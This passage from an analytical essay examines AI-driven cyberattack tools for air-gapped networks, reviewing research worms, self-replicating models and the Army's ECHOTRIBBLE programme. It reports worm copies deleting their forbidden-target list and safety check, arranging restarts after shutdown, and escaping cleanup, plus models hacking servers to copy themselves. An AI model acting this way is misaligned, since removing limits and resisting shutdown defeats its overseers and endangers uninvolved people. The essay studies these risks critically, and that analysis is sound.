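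The paper's threat model makes the same assumption. The worm starts out using GPUs on machines it has already infected outside the target network, then shifts its planning to GPUs it finds inside. In an isolated network, the first infected machine would have to run the model itself, or the worm would have to reach a suitable machine by following stored rules. The study did not test either case.

The worm could also download software packages during the runs, from a store of saved copies that replaced the internet. Many of these downloads would have failed in a truly isolated plant.

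The main runs are therefore good evidence that a model of this size can direct a week of attacks without a person. The smaller test is reasonable evidence that the worm can install its model on a captured machine. Nobody has yet published a run in which a worm did both inside a network with no outside help.

### A network without a link and a machine without one

The Toronto worm runs its own model, but infected machines without GPUs still depend on a communication link, because their copies of the worm send requests to copies on machines that have GPUs. That link is now inside the victim's network.

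An imaginary water company has disconnected its control network from the internet. The network has 18 ordinary workstations and one server that uses a powerful GPU to check camera images for leaks. An engineer also has a laptop, which she connects to the network on Mondays and takes to remote pumps for the rest of the week. A worm with its own model has infected all 20 machines.

| Situation | Malware with a hosted model | Worm with a model on the camera server | Malware with stored rules |
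|---|---|---|---|
| Control network connected to the internet | Can plan | Can plan | Can act |
| Control network disconnected | Cannot plan | Can plan | Can act |
| Camera server switched off | Cannot plan | Cannot plan | Can act |
| Laptop out at the pumps | Cannot plan | Cannot plan on the laptop | Can act |

The laptop is in the same position as the programming computers that Symantec thought Stuxnet had to infect. A worm that could plan only when it could reach the camera server would be no more adaptive on the laptop than Stuxnet was.

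The company's staff may not be able to find every infected workstation, but switching off one server would stop all of them from planning. This would be harder on a network with several GPUs, because the worm is designed to send its requests to another GPU if one becomes unavailable. Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm has no single point of failure, but this is true only where it has captured more than one suitable machine.

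By one estimate, manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them large enough to run the model. But these mostly went to cloud providers, research groups and large companies. A substation control room or a small heating plant probably has none, so isolated industrial networks may be the worst fit for the worm. An isolated research laboratory with its own computing cluster would suit it better.

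*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the worm study as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, since the researchers deliberately did nothing to hide the worm. It accepts that a widely distributed worm might keep running after its original attacker had gone, but lists ways to stop its spread: dividing the network, isolating machines, cancelling passwords and repairing flaws. All 33 machines in the test could reach one another, and none had software to detect attacks. The researchers had also planted at least one flaw in each machine, though they copied the flaws from real cases.

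### Copies that escaped their limits

The researchers accidentally included a file of administrator passwords with the worm in one run, which they left out of the main results. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

The people searching had full access to every machine and knew what they were looking for. An operator with no link to an isolated network couldn't search it, and the network's owners would have to search without knowing how the worm worked.

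The worm also removed some of the limits placed on it. As an extra precaution, the researchers had given it a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack. At various points, a copy found the list and removed the address of the machine it was about to attack. The worm also had a check to prevent accidental use outside the laboratory, which copies deleted after it stopped new copies from starting on certain machines. In two runs, a copy arranged for another to restart if someone shut it down, although it had not been instructed to do this.

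The behaviour is easy to overinterpret. The model had a goal, and some of the limits in its way were in files the program could edit. Even so, the behaviour weakens the case for relying on stored limits when a tool cannot be recalled. Stuxnet could not rewrite its rules, even if they were badly chosen, but an adaptive tool that can edit its own code may not keep an expiry date or a list of forbidden targets.

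The outer barriers held in the laboratory because the researchers had put them on the computers running the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. An attacker usually cannot build such a barrier around someone else's plant.

### A model that copies itself

A month earlier, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research had tested the step that the Toronto researchers separated from their main runs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) examines whether a model could break into a server, copy its own files there and start a working duplicate.

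In the basic test, the model ran on one part of a GPU server and attacked a web application on another part, over a closed internal network. The researchers gave it the address to attack but not the method. It had to find the flaw, obtain a password, transfer the model and get it to answer a request. The most successful of four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) did this in 16 of 48 runs, or 33 percent. The least successful failed in all 25 of its runs.

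The researchers also tested hosted models, which can't copy themselves because only the provider has their files, so they had to install one of the open-weight models instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in only two of 36. The increase is better evidence of how quickly the skill is improving than of progress in malware for isolated networks, where a hosted model would be out of reach.

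All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. For a tool in an isolated network, refusals should count as failures, because the tool stops when the model refuses and no operator can reach it to reword the request.

In the tests of repeated copying, the success rate depends heavily on whether refusals are counted. The researchers had a successful copy of the largest open-weight model tested attack a second server, then had a successful second copy attack a third. At the third step, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs and produced a working copy in six. Air and colleagues report a success rate of 6 percent, which excludes refusals. The rate across all runs is about 1 percent.

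The best-known part of the study is a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started a model on the first machine with a single instruction. It broke into the second and installed a copy, which did the same to the third, and so on. The sequence took two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. One success shows that repeated copying is possible, but not how often it would work.

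It was also online, on rented cloud servers with public internet addresses. In some of the study's other successful runs, the model downloaded a fresh copy of its files from the internet instead of transferring its own. However, a finished copy that had all its files would need no outside connection, which is the study's most relevant finding for isolated networks.

Moving those files would be a serious obstacle. The largest model took up about 119 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times the roughly one megabyte of hidden space that the USB worm Fanny used on each drive. Modern drives can hold that much, but the transfer would take a while, and someone who uses the drive for work would probably notice it.

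The study included no industrial equipment, and every target had a suitable GPU. Each web application had one planted, low-difficulty flaw. The applications also stored the passwords the model needed, which Air and colleagues admit is rare in practice. They suggest that finding servers with both a GPU and an exploitable flaw is probably the main obstacle to such copying on the open internet.

### Models small enough for ordinary computers

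Both studies assume a victim with a GPU that few computers have. The two remaining studies asked whether a much smaller model would do.

At the University of Virginia, You and colleagues studied whether a language model could replace the human operator of a remote access trojan, a type of malware that lets an intruder control a computer from elsewhere. Their model had eight billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, whose number is a rough measure of its size. They did not build a trojan. The model ran on the attacker's side of an isolated laboratory and sent commands to a practice machine designed for students to break into.

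In results published in August 2026, the agent attempted 55 tasks over three runs, with each task targeting one service on the practice machine. It completed six tasks, succeeding against the same two services in every run. For both services, a scan had already pointed to a single obvious action. The agent failed when it had to work out the next step from several clues, and after a failure it often reworded the same command instead of trying something different.

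The model may not have contributed to the six successes. The researchers' own program had already ranked the services by how promising they looked, with one of the two at the top. They acknowledge that a simple program working down the list might have done just as well, and that they didn't test this. Instructions for breaking into the practice machine have also been online for years, so the model may have reproduced answers from its training data.

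The agent failed at the same services every time, so trying again on the same machine would probably have gained it little. This weakens the argument by You and colleagues that such an agent could still be dangerous because a process that succeeds one time in ten takes almost no effort to repeat. Repetition helps an attacker who can try thousands of different computers on the internet, but it is much less useful against one isolated plant.

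Hortea and colleagues used even smaller models, seven of them, with between about 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Their study, published in October 2026, comes closest to stating the link-loss argument. They propose malware that carries a small model so that it can work without an outside connection, including in air-gapped networks. They give stealth as a second reason.

The researchers tested only one part of this idea. The models had to write short programs to list the files on a computer and to open a backdoor, two tasks an intruder might want done after breaking in. The researchers ran the programs in a sealed test environment to check whether they worked. The test included no target to break into and no vulnerability to find.

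Models with fewer than 300 million parameters almost never produced a working program. The largest model did much better when the researchers described step by step how the program should work. The figures below show the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

| Task for the largest model | General request | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|
| List files, in Python | 72% | 99.8% |
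| List files, in Lua | 30% | 91% |
| Open a backdoor, in Python | 5% | 43% |
| Open a backdoor, in Lua | 0% | 90% |

A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, did worse with the same help. Its success rate at listing files in Python fell from 81 to 20 percent.

The largest model improved because a person did the planning. Someone who can describe every step of a program in advance could usually write the program too. The model may still make the malware harder to recognise, because the code differs each time, but it makes few decisions that an operator would otherwise have made. Most of what the test measured is closer to preprogrammed autonomy than to adaptive autonomy.

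A backdoor is also an odd choice for malware meant to work in isolation. A backdoor lets someone connect from elsewhere, so on an isolated network it would be useful only to an intruder already inside.

Hortea and colleagues ran their models on a server with a 32-gigabyte GPU, so they did not show how the models would perform on an ordinary victim's computer. They conclude that models this small are not yet reliable enough to replace hand-written malware and still need too much computing power to be widely used in malware. They expect both limits to ease as small models improve.

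### Four tests, and no plant

| | Toronto worm | Self-replication | Eight-billion-parameter agent | Models under two billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off from outside help? | No internet, but the model ran outside the target network | The basic test used a closed network; the four-machine chain used the internet | Isolated laboratory, with the model on the attacker's side | No live target |
| Did the model run on a victim's machine? | Only in a separate test | Yes, on rented or laboratory GPU servers | No | No |
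| Planted flaws? | Yes, modelled on real ones | Yes, one easy flaw per target | Yes, on a practice machine | None needed |
| Industrial equipment? | A virtual machine imitating a sensor | None | None | None |

The last row may matter most for targets like those in the earlier cases. The Toronto network included an imitation industrial sensor with a missing access check, but the sensor was an ordinary virtual machine. None of the four studies involved a controller running a pump, a turbine or a chemical process.

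All the agents in these studies learned by trial and error. The Toronto worm failed in more than half of its attempts to gain administrator access, but this hindered it little because a failed attack on an undefended office server usually has no consequences. Guan and colleagues do, however, list a type of failure in which the worm used the right attack but the target was no longer responding properly, probably because of an earlier attempt.

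In a chemical plant, an earlier failed attempt could have ended the operation. A simple retry rule may have led Triton to shut down the Saudi plant, exposing the malware. Stuxnet's developers avoided trial and error at Natanz by practising on a copy of the equipment beforehand. An AI agent in an unfamiliar plant would have no such copy and would be experimenting on the machinery it was supposed to attack.

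## 2026: the case that AI agents will act further from their operators

The conclusion of an extended form of the link-loss argument is that attackers will send AI agents into chemical plants and other networks where nobody can reach them, even though trial and error is a bad way to learn about a chemical plant. The argument has four premises.

1. Attackers will lose their command links more often.
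2. Fixed rules will fail in networks that a tool's developers do not know well.
3. AI agents will be able to make the decisions that fixed rules get wrong.
4. States will accept less control over their tools in return.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if fixed rules worked well enough, an operator who lost the link could keep using timers and target checks, as Stuxnet's developers did.

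### Disconnection as a defence

Defenders now plan to cut links on purpose. The Australian guidance, for example, includes a step-by-step plan for isolating an industrial network. An intruder could therefore keep a good connection through years of peace and lose it during the conflict it was meant for.

Iran did something similar nationwide in June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Israel. The government cut most of the population off from the global internet for several days, which officials justified as protection against Israeli cyberattacks. Iran's domestic network kept some services running. An intruder abroad would have lost direct contact with most ordinary computers in the country, including those whose owners had taken no precautions.

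The shutdown is weaker evidence for the premise than it first appears. Cutting connections at the border doesn't separate computers inside the country from one another, so an accomplice in Tehran could still have passed on orders. Anyone with a smuggled satellite terminal could have done the same, and many Iranians had one. A government may also exempt the ministries and companies that need to communicate abroad, which are likely to be the ones a foreign intelligence service cares about. There is no publicly known case of a tool acting alone during the shutdown because its operators had lost contact with it.

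The long-term trend also goes against the premise. Owners have kept connecting industrial systems to other networks, so an intruder's link to a plant is probably better on an ordinary day than it would have been when Stuxnet was being developed. The narrower claim that links which have worked for months are likely to fail in a crisis is more convincing.

That version gives an attacker less need for an agent, since months of contact leave time to prepare fixed rules. If a company has begun to disconnect its remote workers, an operator who recognises the plan can also order the attack before the company reaches the last stage. This would require no autonomy, though it would still be alarming because it rewards striking before a war has properly begun.

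### Rules that no longer fit

Several known tools failed, or would have failed, because the target differed from what their developers expected. Iranian engineers changed the layout of the cascades at Natanz, and Stuxnet 0.5 could not adapt its attack. The intruders at the Polish heating plant could not connect to some of the motor drives. Rules for moving through an office network probably go out of date fastest, because staff often change passwords and replace laptops.

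But a state usually chooses a target first and then studies it, sometimes for years. In peacetime, it rarely badly wants to damage a network it knows little about. This is more likely in a war, when a commander may suddenly want to stop a port or depot that nobody has studied. The premise therefore applies more to armies than to intelligence services. It also applies more to office computers than to industrial controllers, which can stay in service for decades.

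Fixed rules also have an advantage in a tool that nobody can recall, because they often fail by doing nothing. If a stored model number matches no controller, the pumps keep running, and the attacker has lost a tool and some months of work. An agent in the same position may look for something else to attack.

### What the agents can do

There is strong evidence that AI models are getting better at intrusion. According to an article in Just Security, the AI security research firm Irregular documented a "capability shift" in which the most advanced models scored close to zero on expert-level tests of offensive security until mid-2025 and reached 60 percent by late autumn. In February 2026, OpenAI rated its model 5.3-Codex "High" on its cybersecurity risk scale. The article says the company had determined that the model could attack well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or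 give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

The same article discusses "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" (HACCAs), AI systems that would be able to plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The article suggests that, on current trends, HACCAs could be technically feasible before the end of the decade, but acknowledges that such projections have obvious limitations.

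The definition of a HACCA covers oversight but not connection. An agent that stayed online for three months on rented cloud servers would qualify if its owner chose not to supervise it closely. Its extreme autonomy would have nothing to do with lost links. The rapid improvement was also in the largest models, which mostly run on their providers' servers. The local models that researchers tested in 2026 either needed costly graphics processors or performed poorly.

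*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* is more useful here because it deals with communications directly. It suggests that agents could reduce the need for remote command but may perform poorly on a victim's own machines. An attacker could therefore most want an agent on the machines where it performs poorly. Smaller models will presumably improve, so this objection should weaken over time, but a target such as a heating plant still won't have the computing cluster needed to run larger ones.

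Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Even if he is right, his forecast doesn't show what an agent could do in a network that is not on the internet.

### Twelve decisions in a port

An invented example shows how an agent might help an attacker and what drawbacks it might have. A navy fuels its ships from pumps on a control network, which the port disconnects whenever the alert level rises. An attacker wants to stop the pumps on the night a convoy is due. Once inside the network, the attacker's tool has to get 12 decisions right to do this, such as which computer to try next, which of two controllers with the same label is in use, and whether the ships have arrived.

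If the tool's stored rules have a 95 percent chance of suiting each of 12 independent decisions, the tool would complete all 12 in about 54 percent of runs (0.95¹²).

Now suppose an agent notices when a rule doesn't suit the situation and finds another way in four cases out of five. It gets each decision right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and it completes 0.99¹², or about 89 percent, of runs. An improvement of four percentage points per decision reduces failures from 46 percent of runs to 11 percent.

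The risk that the agent exceeds its limits also grows with each step. If 0.5 percent of its steps go outside the scope the attacker permitted, about 6 percent of 12-step runs (1 − 0.995¹²) will include at least one such step. The agent might, for example, switch off a power supply that the fuel pumps share with the port's fire hydrants. If the port were still connected, a person could review each step beforehand, and catching nine out of ten of these mistakes would reduce the share of such runs to 0.6 percent.

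An agent may also take far more than twelve steps. The Toronto worm sent hundreds of requests to its model for each machine it attacked. At the same error rate of one step in 200, an agent that took 200 steps would leave its permitted scope at least once in 63 percent of runs.

These figures all assume that the decisions fail independently, which is unrealistic because they share causes. The rules may all come from one stolen diagram of the port, in which case nearly all of them will work if the diagram is accurate, and many will fail together if it is two years old. With a success rate of 95 percent per decision, the tool could complete anywhere from 40 to 95 percent of runs. It completes 95 percent if either all 12 rules suit the port or none do, and 40 percent if no two decisions ever fail in the same run, because each then spoils a different 5 percent of runs.

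An agent's mistakes probably cluster too. An agent that treats an off-limits pump as a permitted target is likely to repeat the error. The share of runs with an out-of-scope step could then be as low as 0.5 percent, but the agent would go wrong at every step of those runs. Copies of the same model in other ports might all make the same mistake, so an army that released 50 of them could not count on their errors being independent.

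An early mistake also makes later decisions harder for both rules and agents. If the tool sets off an alarm at the third step, the staff start looking for it while it still has nine decisions to make.

The 99 percent assumed for the agent is generous by current standards. The Toronto worm failed in more than half of its attempts to gain administrator access and made up for this by trying again. The port's attacker may have only one night, which would limit the number of retries.

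### Giving up control

Fully autonomous operations would be "extraordinarily valuable" to states, according to Just Security. MeriTalk reported that Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, told a conference in October 2026 that the Army could not shy away from the technology "because of potential fears". He expects adversaries to use AI whatever rules the United States adopts.

A state can want autonomous agents and still want to be able to stop them. States often attack to change what another state does, and this only works if they can call off the attack. If an agent shuts down a port the day after two governments sign a ceasefire, the other side may reasonably conclude that the ceasefire is over. An agent that copies itself could also end up in an ally's network. The USB channels in espionage tools and the cables on fibre-optic drones reflect the same wish to stay in control.

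US military researchers also have doubts. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues describe a "control deficit" in which AI agents are changing cyber operations faster than armies can develop the means to use them responsibly. The problems include the agents' technical weaknesses, a lack of trust between operators and agents, and inadequate governance. The researchers start from an attack in September 2025 that they call the first documented autonomous one. This is presumably the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November, although people still made some of the decisions in it.

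### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army is now trying to buy something close to the tool that the argument predicts. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published by The Intercept on 19 October 2026, draws on documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to potential contractors. They describe ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets there, which can mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. A question-and-answer document for vendors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

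Much of the programme was already public. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, runs it with Army Cyber Command's technology centre and posts material about it online. According to one of the CFIC pages that Stanciuc (2026) reviewed in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and must work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems".

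| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 June | CFIC and the technology centre hold an event in Augusta for 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services and an Air Force cyber squadron |
| 16 July | A notice on a federal contracting site asks companies for white papers; 65 arrive |
| 6–8 October | Five companies present to an assessment team, which picks one bid on the last day |
| 13 October | All the companies have heard whether they succeeded |
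| About 23 November | Planned delivery of a prototype |

The November date is hard to reconcile with the rest of the schedule. According to slides from the June event, the prototype is due about six months after work starts, but the statement of work and the contract were still to come when CFIC announced its choice in October. Six months from October is April 2027, so either some work began earlier or the slides are out of date. CFIC has not named the company, and as of 20 October it was not publicly known whether a working tool existed.

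Stanciuc describes an example from the slides in which the software starts on a laptop, searches the local network and produces separate versions of itself for a Windows 11 PC, an Apple desktop and an iPad. Help Net Security adds that the agent should be lightweight, which makes sense for an iPad but is hard to combine with a language model as demanding as the Toronto worm's. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents might use a much smaller model, share one on a better machine nearby, or depend on an outside connection after all, which would not work in an air-gapped network.

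### Isolation or stealth?

The passages made public so far from ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements for industry list isolation and autonomy side by side, but they do not give isolation as the reason for autonomy, as the link-loss argument would. The vendor document is not public in full, so it may contain such a reason.

The public wording points to motives other than isolation. CFIC asks for minimal oversight in cloud-native systems as well as air-gapped ones, and an operator can normally reach a cloud system. If isolation were the main reason, the Army might have asked for an agent that takes orders when it has a connection and decides for itself when it doesn't. The NATO research group designed its defensive agent that way in 2018. The published requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE don't limit the agent's autonomy to times when it has no connection.

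Stealth explains more of the requirements. According to Help Net Security's summary of the documents, the agents should report to the Army as little as possible, hide any necessary transmissions, and destroy themselves when they finish, ideally before the victim notices. The requirement to hide transmissions implies that the agents can transmit, and the programme's official name, "Agentic C2 Framework Tool", also suggests that command and control plays some part in the design.

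Saving labour is another plausible motive. Biddle notes that soldiers at computers have done most of the Army's hacking until now, and that the command wants to hand some attacks over to AI. The documents also call for "Self-Directed Behavior". Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* says the Army considers minimal oversight necessary for the level of autonomy it wants. That reasoning is circular and doesn't explain why the Army wants that level.

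ECHOTRIBBLE is therefore good evidence that an army will consider giving up close control of an offensive tool, but it does little to show that lost links are the reason. For missions in air-gapped networks, lost links may well be part of the reason.

Operators would keep some control through triggers, set before release, that specify what to attack and where. But these are stored limits, and some copies of the Toronto worm edited theirs. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, told The Intercept that it was "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI systems a mandate to neutralise threats, since such systems had already attacked unintended targets. Krueger also founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but recent events support his point about unintended targets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging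 Face without anyone telling them to.

Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security firm Abundant, worries that an agent might pass through a US water utility because an adversary had set up its command servers there, and shut down the utility on the way, according to remarks that Tom's Hardware quotes from The Intercept. An operator could probably still reach the agent, since a utility that hosts someone's command servers is online. The harm Anderson describes would come from the Army's choice to supervise the agent lightly, so a better link would help only if an operator used it to supervise the agent more closely.

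### What the Army allows now

A week before The Intercept's report, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, described a much more cautious practice. "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," he told the conference where Pugh also spoke, according to MeriTalk. Since April, his command has been training agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and it uses them for attack as well as defence. In August he had said that the Army had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*.

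This doesn't contradict the plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, because Eubank was talking about current work and ECHOTRIBBLE had no contract yet. He also made clear that the restrictions are temporary. Each agent starts with the permissions of a new human operator, and the command expands them as the agent proves reliable. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes him asking, "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" He said that none of the agents had strayed yet.

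That method depends on a link, because human operators check the agents' work every day and retrain them when they make mistakes. Nobody could do this for an agent in an isolated enemy network, so a good record under daily supervision would be fairly weak evidence of how the agent behaves after a month alone. A step-by-step approach leads naturally to an agent that works unsupervised on the Army's own network, but sending one where no supervision is possible would be a much larger step.

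The Army wants autonomy on its own network for speed. Its Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that respond to intruders within limits set by a human operator, so that nobody has to get to a keyboard at once. The Army received more than 100 submissions and planned to make two awards on 16 October. Pugh had said in August that the agents might in future respond "even autonomously", according to DefenseScoop. If the Army delegates decisions on a network it controls and can normally reach in full, it will probably do the same in enemy networks, whether or not the command link holds.

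### Slower orders, narrower tools, or no attack

An operator who expects to lose the link has options besides an agent. In the port, a maintenance worker might carry a USB drive onto the control network once a week. Perhaps eight of the 12 decisions can wait that long, including which controller is the right one and which pumps to leave alone. A person makes those eight using the reports on the drive, and the tool follows stored rules for the other four.

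| Approach | Completes the attack | Runs with an out-of-scope step |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rules for all 12 decisions | 54% | 0% |
| Agent for all 12 decisions | 89% | 6% |
| Delayed orders for eight decisions, stored rules for four | 81% | 0% |
| No attack | 0% | 0% |

These figures keep the assumption of independence and add two more, that the person is always right about the eight decisions and that a stored rule does no harm when it doesn't suit the situation. Both make the alternatives look better than they are. The retry rule in Triton was simple code, and it may have shut down a refinery. But the comparison shows how much a slow channel can help by reducing the number of decisions in a row that the tool has to make alone.

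It also shows that the agent succeeds about 35 percentage points more often than stored rules but adds an out-of-scope step in about 6 percent of runs. An attacker who weighs the two would prefer the agent as long as the harm from such a run is less than about six times the value of a successful attack. The agent succeeds only seven points more often than delayed orders, so to prefer it over them, the attacker would need the harm to be less than about 1.2 times that value. These thresholds predict behaviour only for attackers who count the harm honestly, because an attacker who doesn't care about the port's firefighters will count it as low.

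Delayed orders need someone who enters the port regularly, and a port on high alert may search its maintenance workers or send them home. The channel could then fail at the same time as the network link. An attacker who expects this can settle the eight decisions while the worker still has access and leave only the last four to the tool.

The other way to shorten the chain is to build a narrower tool. Instead of finding the pumps from anywhere in the network, it could target one controller of a known model and expire a few days after the convoy. Good intelligence can also raise the probability for each rule from 95 to 99 percent, which was the agent's only contribution in the example. This preparation takes time and people, and it doesn't help against a port that nobody has studied. An agent has the greatest advantage at such a port, but that is also where it is hardest to tell the agent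 in advance what to leave alone.

If an agent is the only tool available, not attacking becomes the best choice in the example once the harm from an out-of-scope run exceeds about 15 times the value of success. The harm from dry hydrants next to a burning fuel store could easily reach that level. The legal duty to take feasible precautions would also weigh against releasing an agent into a port where the attacker cannot tell the hydrants from the fuel pumps. The attacker could instead wait for the port to reconnect or stop the convoy some other way.
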